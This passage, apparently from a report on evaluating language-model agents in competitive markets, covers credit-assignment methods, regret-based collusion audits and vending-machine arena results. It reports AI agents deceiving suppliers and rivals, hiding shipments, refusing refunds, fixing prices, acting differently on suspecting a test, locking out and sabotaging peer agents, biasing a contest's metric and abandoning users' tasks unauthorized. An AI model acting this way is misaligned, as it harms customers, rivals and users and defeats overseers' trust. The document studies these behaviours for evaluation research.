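The Scores cover only the eight firms. As in the Cournot example, sellers can all gain by producing less while buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Something similar could have happened in *CEO Arena*. If rivals did better next to Astra because they spent less on innovation, their customers may have ended up with worse products. Buyers may have lost while rivals gained the $350,000, or they may have gained too. Yan and colleagues did not measure consumer welfare, but they could estimate it because their simulated customers choose products according to a known formula.

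*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) measures the gains of both buyers and sellers. In its markets, sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need, as a mechanic does with a broken car. Buyers almost always gained more than sellers, mainly because competition pushed prices down. Measuring only the sellers' profits would therefore miss more than half of the gains in most of the agents' markets. In an earlier experiment with people, sellers often earned more than buyers.

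### Credit for a joint result

Two older methods also measure an agent's contribution to a group. Wolpert and Tumer developed the idea behind difference rewards around 2000, as a way to train agents that share a goal. Let G(a) be the group's total result when the agents do a. Agent i's difference reward is

D_i = G(a) – G(a, with i's action replaced by a default)

A difference reward resembles the market change in *CEO Arena* if G is the sum of all Scores and the default is Rule. The main distinction is that difference rewards usually hold the other agents' actions fixed, whereas Yan and colleagues let the rivals adapt for 500 days.

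Lloyd Shapley published Shapley values in 1953, the same year as his stochastic games. If the agents joined the group one at a time, each agent's credit would be the change in the total when it joined. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

Suppose that one agent working alone completes ten jobs an hour. Two agents complete 12 between them, but three complete only nine, because their requests clog the queue. The three agents are identical, so each completes three jobs. The table shows how the answers differ for one of these three agents. An agent that sends no requests serves as both the reference policy and the default.

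| Method | Result for one agent | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | Jobs the agent completes |
| Matched replacement | +3 for itself, –6 for the other two, –3 in total | Who gains and loses from its presence |
| Difference reward | –3 | How its presence changes the group's total |
| Shapley value | 3 | Its share of the credit for the total |

Each agent's Shapley value is 3. The first agent to join adds ten jobs, the second adds two and the third takes away three, and each agent is equally likely to join first, second or third, so the average is (10 + 2 – 3) / 3 = 3. Shapley values always add up to the group's total, here nine jobs, so they are suited to dividing a payment. They would be a poor guide to whether the group needs a third agent, because each agent's value is positive even though the group would do better with only two.

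The difference reward answers that question correctly, and it is also useful in training. The term being subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising the group's total. An agent rewarded for its own jobs would join the queue as the third member, while one trained on difference rewards would stay out. But the three difference rewards add up to –9 in a group that completed nine jobs, so they can't be treated as shares of the result. They also don't show which agents are made worse off, which matters if the agents work for different owners.

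In the opening example, total sales are 100 with either agent, so switching from the old agent to the better one has a difference reward of zero. Each seller's Shapley value is ten sales, whichever agent it uses, because the first seller to arrive always brings in all 100 and the others add nothing. Both methods show that the better agent creates no new sales, but not that five sellers took ten sales from the other five.

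Shapley values also require many runs. In *CEO Arena*, either a model or Rule could run each of the eight firms, which makes 2⁸ = 256 line-ups. With three seeds per line-up, that is 768 runs instead of 27. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by sampling some of the possible orders. But most of the 256 line-ups contain three or more copies of Rule, so the average would largely describe markets that differ from the one with eight language models.

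## Judging single decisions

Matched replacement and Shapley values both start from what agents have earned by the end of a run. Decision-level evaluation instead scores an agent's individual choices, given what it knew when it made them. The case for it has three premises:

1. An agent controls only its own choices.
2. Its results also depend on luck and on what its rivals do.
3. A fair evaluation should track what the agent controls.

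If all three hold, a fair evaluation should score the choices and not the results.

The two days on the sandwich street that B began with $150 can serve as an example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A cuts its price on day one, and B has to order before knowing whether A will. The table shows B's profit over both days.

| | B orders fifty | B orders thirty |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its price (90%) | $100 | $80 |
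| A cuts its price (10%) | $10 | $80 |
| Average | $91 | $80 |

Ordering fifty earns B $11 more on average than the smaller order, and is the better choice as long as the chance of a price cut is below 22%. If A cuts its price, B ends up $70 worse off than it would have with the smaller order, but ordering fifty was still a good decision.

The premise about control is too simple, because today's choices help determine which choices an agent will face tomorrow. B could afford only forty sandwiches on day two because of what it had ordered on day one. Evaluators who took each situation as given would excuse agents that caused their own problems, so they have to score the early choices too, including failures to act. An evaluator who graded only submitted decisions would overlook the many deadlines that Claude Sonnet 5 missed in *CEO Arena*.

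Good and bad luck average out over many runs, but a hundred runs of *CoffeeBench* would cost about $12,400 for a single line-up. More runs also don't average out the effect of the rivals, who are the same every time. It is debatable whether rivals should count as luck at all, since an agent can influence them and dealing with them is part of the skill that a market tests.

Some evaluations are meant to predict results rather than to judge the agent fairly. A company that wants an agent to run its vending machine needs to know how much money the agent will make, whether or not the agent deserves the credit. Scoring individual choices also requires someone to decide what a good choice would have been, and that person may understand the market less well than the agent does.

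### Bad results and bad decisions

People find it hard to ignore results even when they think they should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from –3 to 3. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man's heart. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and –0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

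Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, a success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The true effect may be larger, because every student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The sample was only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

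Baron and Hershey point out that results can be fair evidence of how good a decision was when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If an evaluator doesn't know how often A cuts its price, B's loss is a reason to suspect that price cuts are common and that B should have been more careful. A language-model agent's transcript shows what the agent had read before it chose, so an evaluator has less need to rely on the result in this way.

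### Advantage

One way to score a choice is to compare it with what the agent usually does. Let V(s) be the agent's continuation value in state s under its usual policy, and Q(s, c) its continuation value if it chooses c now and returns to that policy afterwards. The advantage of c is the difference:

Adv(s, c) = Q(s, c) – V(s)

If B usually orders fifty sandwiches, ordering thirty has an advantage of 80 – 91 = –$11.

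Advantages are useful because they add up to a comparison of whole policies. This identity goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent starts in state s₀ and follows a new policy instead of its usual one, then

V_new(s₀) – V_usual(s₀) = E[Σ γ^t Adv(s_t, c_t)]

Here s_t and c_t are the state and the choice at step t, and E is the average over possible runs under the new policy. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives the identity one step at a time. On average, each advantage equals the payoff at that step, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. In the sum, the value of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel, leaving the total payoff under the new policy minus V_usual(s₀).

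For example, consider a three-day run using the street's one-day price table, in which both agents have enough cash and order exactly what they sell. A charges $4 on day one and then copies B's price from the day before. B's usual policy is to charge $4 every day, which earns it $150. Its new policy is to charge $3.80 every day.

| Day | A's price | B's profit that day | Value of the days left, usual policy | Value at the start of the day, usual policy | Advantage |
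|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $56 | $80 | $150 | –$14 |
| 2 | $3.80 | $40 | $30 | $80 | –$10 |
| 3 | $3.80 | $40 | $0 | $30 | +$10 |

The advantages add up to –$14. The new policy earns $56 + $40 + $40 = $136, which is $14 less than $150. B's price cut on day one brings in $6 more that day, but its advantage is negative because A will charge $3.80 the next day.

Under the one-shot deviation principle, a policy is a best response from every state if the agent can never gain by departing from it once and then returning. This follows from the identity because if no choice has a positive advantage in any state, no sum of advantages can be positive, so no other policy can do better. The principle holds for finite runs, and for infinite ones if payoffs are bounded and γ is below 1.

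In the example, B can face five situations, one on the first day and two on each later day, depending on A's price. With two prices to choose from in each situation, B has 32 possible policies, but an evaluator has to check only five departures from the one B uses. Charging $4 every day fails the check because B could earn $56 instead of $50 on the last day by cutting its price. Charging $4 on the first two days and $3.80 on the last passes, and earns B $156 in total.

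### When the rivals change

A's reactions cause no difficulty in this example, because A always follows the rule "copy B" and the continuation values include the effects of that rule. Nor do the reactions of a language-model agent that lowers its price after reading about a rival's price cut, because its policy includes that response.

The calculation fails if the rival's policy changes. Suppose B adopts the policy that earns $156, and A's owner notices the lost sales on day three and replaces A with an agent that always charges $3.80 on the last day. B then earns 50 + 50 + 40 = $140, less than the $150 it earned before it switched policies. Every advantage was correct for the old A, but replacing A changed B's environment. The course notes *Approximate Planning* give separate versions of the identity for comparisons across environments, and these must also account for how the environments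 differ.

In a shared market, a decision's score depends on the rivals' policies, so an evaluator has to estimate it again whenever someone retrains a rival, replaces it with another model or gives it notes from earlier runs. The one-shot deviation principle has the same limit, since it identifies a best response only to the rivals' current policies.

Estimating advantages also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate V(s) for a language-model agent, but in a simulation an evaluator can estimate advantages by saving the state, trying each choice and continuing the run several times. A firm in *CEO Arena* has about 71 decision periods, so ten continuations for each of two choices would take about 1,400 partial runs to score one firm in one run. Ten may be too few, because the results in *CEO Arena* varied so much between repeats with the same seed.

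### Removing luck from poker

In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) present a more efficient way to separate skill from luck in poker. They describe a hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Three shared cards then appear, two of them sixes. Bob wins a large pot, but the researchers conclude that Alice outplayed him because she bet well before those cards appeared and limited her losses afterwards.

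Their method, DIVAT, turns this reasoning into a number. It needs an estimate of how much a player will win from any point in the hand. Whenever chance intervenes, the method replaces the estimate for the card that came with the average over all the cards that could have come:

corrected result = result + Σ (average estimate before the card – estimate after the card)

The same correction would work on the sandwich street. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there is a street festival, and the evaluator expects an agent to earn $140 with a festival and $100 without, or $120 on average. The agent earns $150 in one run with a festival and $105 in another without one.

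| | Festival | No festival | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual profit | $150 | $105 | $127.50 |
| Corrected, estimates $140 and $100 | $130 | $125 | $127.50 |
| Corrected, estimates $200 and $100 | $100 | $155 | $127.50 |

Good estimates shrink the gap between the two runs from $45 to $5. Bad estimates widen it to $55, but the average stays the same. As long as the evaluator knows the probabilities, the correction averages zero however wrong the estimates are, so it is unbiased. Players therefore can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to the estimates.

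Correcting for the effect of the cards leaves the starting value plus the changes in value at the players' own decisions. Zinkevich and colleagues call this an "advantage sum" because those changes resemble advantages.

In a match between an expert and a poker program, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets (the smaller of the game's two fixed bet sizes). With DIVAT, about 100 hands were enough to show that the expert was winning, compared with about 800 from the money alone. When the program played itself, DIVAT needed 5.7 times fewer hands than the money count for the same accuracy.

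Good poker players also choose at random, for example when they bluff, and DIVAT leaves that kind of luck in the result. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for it too when the evaluator knows the probabilities with which at least one player acts. It also averages over the private cards this player could have held. In two-player no-limit poker, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Even after 80,000 hands in one contest, a program's heavy loss to professionals was only on the edge of statistical significance.

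The correction can change an estimated loss into an estimated gain. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals and lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. With AIVAT, the estimate became a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, do not dispute that result, but they used the same hands to show how an evaluator could abuse such corrections. By choosing the estimates after seeing the data, they could make all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, even though poker players can only win what others lose. They could also "prove" for each player both that the player had won and that the player had lost. The corrections are guaranteed to be unbiased only if the evaluator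 fixes the estimates before looking at the results.

Open-ended markets lack much of the information this correction needs. The probabilities in a deck of cards are known, but nobody knows the probability that a supplier will fail or a product will become fashionable. A simulation such as *CEO Arena* has known probabilities for its random events, but its evaluators would still need a good estimate of each firm's final Score from any mixture of prices, stock, research projects and rivals' plans. With poor estimates, the correction can add noise, as it did in one of Kim and Sandholm's tests, where the standard error rose from 88 to 99. AIVAT also needs the probability of every action an agent could have taken, which is hard to obtain for an agent that can write any email.

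### Two kinds of regret

Regret scores choices without estimating continuation values. It compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by acting differently. Of the two main versions, external regret assumes that the other agents would still have done what they did, while policy regret accounts for how they would have reacted.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that external regret loses much of its meaning when others react to the agent's actions. External regret then compares the agent's payoff with what it would earn in an impossible situation where rivals respond to one series of actions while the agent plays another. An agent can achieve low external regret by provoking its rivals so badly that no action would have earned anything.

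The Cournot market shows how much the two measures can differ. A and B each produce 22.5 units, and B will produce 30 forever if A ever produces more. The table shows what A would gain or lose by producing 33.75, if a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Once B reacts, A also produces 30, which is its best response.

| | B's output stays at 22.5 | B reacts |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain in the first round | +$126.56 | +$126.56 |
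| A's gain in each later round | +$126.56 | –$112.50 |
| Total value today | +$1,266 | –$886 |

Measured by external regret, A loses earnings to the same mistake in every round. But its policy regret is zero, because no fixed output would have earned it more once B's reaction is included. B's reaction also makes the advantage of producing more negative.

Policy regret is closer to what A's owner cares about, but it is harder to measure because a record of past rounds doesn't show how B would have reacted to different actions. Arora and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every rival. A rival might punish an agent forever for its first action, which the agent had to choose before it could learn anything. If rivals remember only a limited number of rounds, an agent can repeat each action for a block of rounds and judge it by its average payoff,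 much as a switchback experiment does.

The two measures don't always conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that both can be low when two agents learn with algorithms whose behavior changes little after a few unusual rounds. B's policy in the Cournot market doesn't meet this condition, because a single violation changes its output permanently.

### Auditing sellers by regret

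External regret may be a poor guide to A's own interests, but it identifies the conduct that costs buyers money. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) base an audit on this idea in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. A seller passes if its own records show that it came close to its best response to the market it faced. The auditor doesn't need to see the algorithm's code or prove that sellers had an agreement. A seller that kept producing 22.5 units in the Cournot market would fail, as would the Gemini agents that Yao and colleagues saw settle at that quantity.

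The audit uses calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which is a stricter measure than external regret. A seller has calibrated regret if, for some price it used, a different price would have earned more in those particular rounds. Suppose two sellers have production costs of $0.10 and $0.20, and competition would lead them to charge about $0.50 and $0.55. Instead, both charge $0.66, but the first seller can recognize buyers who won't pay much and offers them $0.30. No single price would have earned this seller more than its two prices did, so it has no external regret. It does have calibrated regret, because charging $0.60 whenever it charged $0.66 would have raised its profit.

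This way of judging decisions deliberately excludes foresight about how rivals will react. Hartline and colleagues regard algorithms that minimize policy regret as problematic because such algorithms can learn to hold back to avoid a rival's reaction. A seller's owner and a competition authority can therefore reach opposite judgments of the same decision without either being wrong.

The 2024 version of the audit required sellers to try every price now and then, so that the auditor could estimate what each price would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by making the assumption least favorable to the seller about prices it never tried. The paper also shows that some learning algorithms pass the audit by acting as if their costs were higher than they are. In the Cournot market, 22.5 units would be the competitive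 output if each unit cost $32.50 to make instead of $10, so an auditor who considers $32.50 plausible would have to pass both sellers.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. According to a theorem in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), an auditor who wants to detect regret half as large needs about four times as many rounds. The auditor also needs about four times as many if the seller tries its rarest price half as often. An agent that sets one price a day might take years to produce a long enough record.

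A seller can also pass a regret test while prices stay high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a market in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything. The other learns its best response, which is also a high price. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026), Hartline replies that this is not collusion, because only the first seller fails to compete. Buyers pay too much either way, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that the harm comes from high prices, not from the policies behind them. An authority that accepts this view would look at prices first, then use regret to identify the seller responsible.

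*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that sellers with low external regret can still reach arbitrarily high prices in one version of a standard pricing market. It also proves that prices end up close to the competitive level if both sellers learn to avoid any price that some other price would have beaten in almost every past round. Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, doesn't meet this condition because it also learns how today's price affects later profits, so it may avoid a price cut that would raise today's profit. Language-model agents that plan ahead could fail to meet it for the same reason.

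Audits of one seller at a time can also miss coordination that is visible only by comparing sellers. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the seller receives the highest bid. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between $0 and $1. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages 67 cents, but if they always choose the same amount, it averages 50 cents. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Regret audits may also miss this if honest bids already contain random variation that the audit must tolerate.

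Copies of one language model could produce such a pattern unintentionally. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid under three prompts each, then removed the part of each bid explained by the details of the order. The remainders had a correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model and almost none between different models. A correlation this weak would cost the seller far less than the example suggests, but it could not be detected from any single agent's record.

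*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes testing the policies themselves. An auditor records the price each frozen pricing policy would set after every combination of past prices, and maps where each combination leads. Among Q-learning sellers, features of this map were strongly correlated with how far profits exceeded the competitive level. The map includes reactions that never occurred during the run, which a regret audit can't observe. It would be much harder to draw for a language model, whose next price may depend on hundreds of past rounds and its own notes.

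### Language models as judges of single steps

Most agent tasks have no payoff table from which to calculate regret, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. The judge reads the task, the rules and the transcript, then grades each step against written criteria or identifies the step where the run went wrong.

Judges do fairly well when they can check one piece of work against a clear rule, as AI reviewers did when they screened programs for cheats in experiments by Vaid and by Hu and colleagues. Finding the decisive mistake in a long transcript is harder. Who&When, a 2025 test, contains failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the run went wrong. The best automated method named the right agent in 54% of cases but the right step in only 14%. Models have improved a lot since then,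 so current judges probably do better.

A judge that reads the whole transcript learns how the run ended and may let that influence its rating of a decision, as Baron and Hershey's students did. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting the transcript off right after the step being judged. In a simulation, they can also test the judge by restarting runs just before the steps it criticized and measuring whether a different choice leads to better results.

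Even an accurate judge needs instructions that specify whose interests count. A judge told to grade each step by the seller's long-run profit should approve of A's decision to keep producing 22.5 units, but one told to grade by what a competitive seller would do should mark the same decision as a fault.

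## Judging whole runs

Someone who grades a single step has to estimate what the step will lead to. Whole-run evaluation avoids this by scoring what had resulted by the end of the run, for one agent or for everyone. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. The worth of a choice depends on the states it leads to and on how other agents react.
2. Neither the agent nor an evaluator usually knows these things when the agent chooses.
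3. The completed run shows them.

The sandwich street example supports the first two. An evaluator who stopped after day one would have put B's loss from A's price cut at $20 instead of $90. In *CEO Arena*, in the week a firm started the slowest research projects, an evaluator could not yet have graded them by their results.

The third premise is weaker. A run shows what followed from the agents' choices, but not what would have followed from different ones. It also combines thousands of choices into one result, so an agent can have a good year despite some terrible decisions.

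Where a run ends can also determine which policy looks better. Suppose the two users of the lake start with 475 tons of fish. They can each catch the joint share every year, or the larger share that users take when they act separately.

| Length of the run | Each user's total catch, joint share | Each user's total catch, larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 623 tons | 638 tons |
| 10 years | 1,247 tons | 1,177 tons |

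Overfishing produces a larger total catch than restraint over five years but a smaller one over ten. An evaluator could correct the five-year score by adding credit for the fish still in the lake. But the evaluator would then have to estimate what those fish are worth, and whole-run evaluation was supposed to avoid that kind of estimate.

### A year of competing vending machines

Andon Labs' vending tests judge agents by whole runs. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge the agent or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs scores only the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock counts for nothing. It estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra, which led the solo ranking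 in September 2026, averaged $15,515.

In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run their own machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored only on its own balance. According to TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs, but human names concealed which model ran which machine. The agents could also complain to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received the same automatic reply and had no other effect.

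OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won that round, although Claude Opus 5 led the solo ranking at the time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third. The table gives total agreements and refunds across all the Arena runs.

| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the July Arena | Agreements broken | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
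| Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 | 1 | – |

TechRepublic presents the $11,182 as the result of competition between agents, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists it as the average of five runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors. It is therefore not comparable with Sol's $7,400.

The change in ranking may mean that Sol deals better with rivals, but it may also be chance. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's solo average and ±$1,338 for Sol's, and the two averages are $1,563 apart. In the Arena, the gap was about $400.

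The newer GPT-6 Sol won three games in the September round, but the round had only four. If three equally good models played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. Sol's average lead of more than $2,400 is better evidence that it is the better model, especially since it also earned the most when run alone. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 in these games and xAI's Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. When each ran alone, Grok was ahead of Opus by about $1,300.

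### What a bank balance leaves out

Opus 5.5 and Grok finished the September games with almost the same balance, but they behaved differently. Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times and decided against it each time. Grok lied to rivals as well as suppliers and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

Misconduct can also look like skill. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price. In the final balance, the 35 cents saved on each soda look the same as savings from honest bargaining.

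Other misconduct hardly affects the balance. Sol paid $655 in refunds over six runs, or about $109 a run, which is 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 would still have come second in July if it had paid as much. Differences of that size are too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs, so an evaluator has to count refunds to know whether an agent pays them.

An agent can also behave better than its competitor and earn more. In an earlier Arena round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both received hundreds of refund requests. GPT-5.5 paid them all and Opus 4.7 paid none, yet GPT-5.5 made more money. GPT-5.5 also quoted real prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented competing offers. But GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

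Broken agreements are harder to interpret than unpaid refunds. Opus 5 broke eleven and Sol only two, but some of these agreements existed to keep prices high. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one case in which all the agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Sol deceived its rivals, but the breach saved customers a cent a bottle, so they had more reason to object to the agreement. The number of broken agreements also depends on how many an agent makes. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, so it had many opportunities to break its word.

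High prices can benefit all sellers if they all keep to them, but starting a cartel doesn't guarantee success. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 finished behind both.

In other business simulations Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models with the same tendency to collude would differ by this much about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But even per email, it wrote about coordinating prices more than twice as often.

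Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier models' deception, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices about twice as high. Honesty may partly explain the higher prices, since Opus 4.7 bargained with invented offers, but the losses to fraud were due to bad judgment.

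### What the prompt asked for

The agents' instructions make this conduct harder to judge. Agents in *Vending-Bench 2* were told that they would be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and in another version of the prompt they were told to do whatever it took to maximize that balance. A page of notes titled *Andon Labs* quotes the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview, which included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little.

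An agent that refuses refunds under such a prompt may be doing what it thinks its owner wants. But the prompt does not require it to refuse them, since GPT-5.5 paid every refund and still beat Opus 4.7. And few owners would want an agent to form an illegal cartel, even if they asked for as much profit as possible.

Agents may also behave differently because they know they are in a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Its successor, Fable 5.2, remembered the research paper behind the test, including that every product had a reference price and a base level of sales, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. When a supplier went out of business, Fable 5.2 suspected a trap, and it thought customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale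 prices, and came twelfth.

The profits and conduct of such an agent may not carry over to a real shop. Testing with real customers would remove this doubt, but real businesses take time to produce usable results. Several of the businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had not made any sales.

### A truce after a lockout

In the vending tests, each agent could do what its prompt asked. Anthropic made this impossible in another experiment by telling each of three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

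Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each, and classified how each run ended. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a solution. Some runs never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle.

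Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 belong in two of these categories. One agent first locked the others out, and later the agents undid this and agreed on a truce. Suppose that in such a run they also removed the harmful code, stopped work and asked a human to decide, as agents did in many of the runs that ended well. Evaluators could judge it in several ways:

| What the evaluator looks at | Judgment of the run |
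|---|---|
| The state at the end | Good, because the agents agreed and nobody was locked out |
| The state during the lockout, if the run had stopped there | Bad, because one agent had won by force |
| The number of agents that completed their task | Bad, because none did |
| Each decision | Mixed, because the lockout was wrong and undoing it was right |
| A matched run with an agent that asks a human at the first conflict | Bad, because that agent could have reached the same result without the sabotage |

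Counting completed tasks rewards the wrong behavior here. The program can run in only one language, so at most one of the three agents can complete its task. A run in which one agent shuts out the others and finishes its work therefore scores higher than a run in which all three stop and ask.

Judging each decision by its advantage might not identify the fault either. Suppose an evaluator gives a run 1 point if it ends in a truce and 0 otherwise. If lockouts by Mythos 5 nearly always lead to a truce, a lockout barely lowers the expected score. The evaluator needs a separate rule that an agent may not take away its colleagues' access without permission.

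Evaluators can also reasonably ask what the agent knew. An agent that repeatedly finds its work undone has some reason to suspect an attack. But agents could see that force was risky. One Mythos Preview agent wrote that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

A run can end peacefully and still have problems. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest between the three versions of the program. An agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, although their users had not authorized them to give up.

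### How many observations a run provides

Anthropic based each model's percentages on 120 runs, not on the 360 agents that took part in them. The run is the right unit to count because its three agents share the same ending. Counting the agents separately would have made the results look more precise than they were.

Agents in one run usually have something in common even if their results are not identical. They face the same swings in demand, copy one another, and may run on the same model. Suppose that m agents share a run, each agent's result has variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m – 1) covariances:

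mσ² + m(m – 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m – 1)ρ]

If the results were independent, the variance would be mσ². Statisticians call the extra factor, 1 + (m – 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would provide the same precision.

The 27 runs of *CEO Arena*, with eight firms each, produced 216 final Scores. If the correlation within a run were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the 216 Scores would carry as much information as 216 / 4.5 = 48 independent Scores. An evaluator who treated all 216 as independent would report a standard error less than half as large as it should be. Even 48 is probably too many, because the 27 runs reuse three seeds and mostly the same models.

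The next table shows how many independent results a single run is worth.

| Agents in the run | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

If the agents' results within a run have correlation ρ, the run provides no more information than 1/ρ independent results, however many agents take part. The DeepMind run in which 14 of 100 agents cheated is therefore weak evidence of how often such agents cheat. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 100 agents would provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the true correlation may well have been higher because the agents learned the exploit from one another. Evaluators who want more precision need more runs, because adding agents to the same run helps little.

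In a competitive market, the correlation can also be negative, because one agent's gain is another's loss. When ten sellers split exactly 100 sales, ρ is –1/9 and the design effect is zero. The average is always ten sales per seller, so the evaluator knows it exactly but can't use it to tell which seller is better.

When two agents are compared in the same run, the variance of the difference between their results is 2σ²(1 – ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, this is half of what it would be if the agents had played in separate runs, because the effect of a bad year on both agents cancels out. A positive correlation therefore makes comparisons more precise, although it makes averages less precise. The difference still includes interference, meaning whatever the two agents did to each other.

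A simple safeguard is to calculate one number per run, such as the average balance or the gap between two agents, and measure how much it varies across runs. For Andon Labs' September games, this leaves four observations instead of twelve.

### Whose result counts

All these calculations need a result to measure, and people in the same market may want different results. On the sandwich street, A gained from its price cut, but the two agents together lost $84. Customers paid less on day one, but ten of them went without a sandwich on day two.

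Andon Labs scores every agent separately, and *CEO Arena* also adds up the results of all firms. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) looks at how results are distributed across a market. In each of ten runs, twenty models each managed a retail firm for six rounds, starting with 22,500 in cash. Each round, the firms bid for a limited supply of goods, then set prices and wrote an advertising slogan. Buyers were more likely to notice firms whose slogans matched their interests, and bought from the cheapest firm they noticed.

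They used several measures of inequality and concentration. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all firms have the same amount and close to 1 if one firm has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 1.

| Measure | Twenty equal firms | Early in the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Share of the four largest firms | 20% | 23% | 33% |
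| HHI | 0.05 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Share of firms still active | 100% | – | about 40% |

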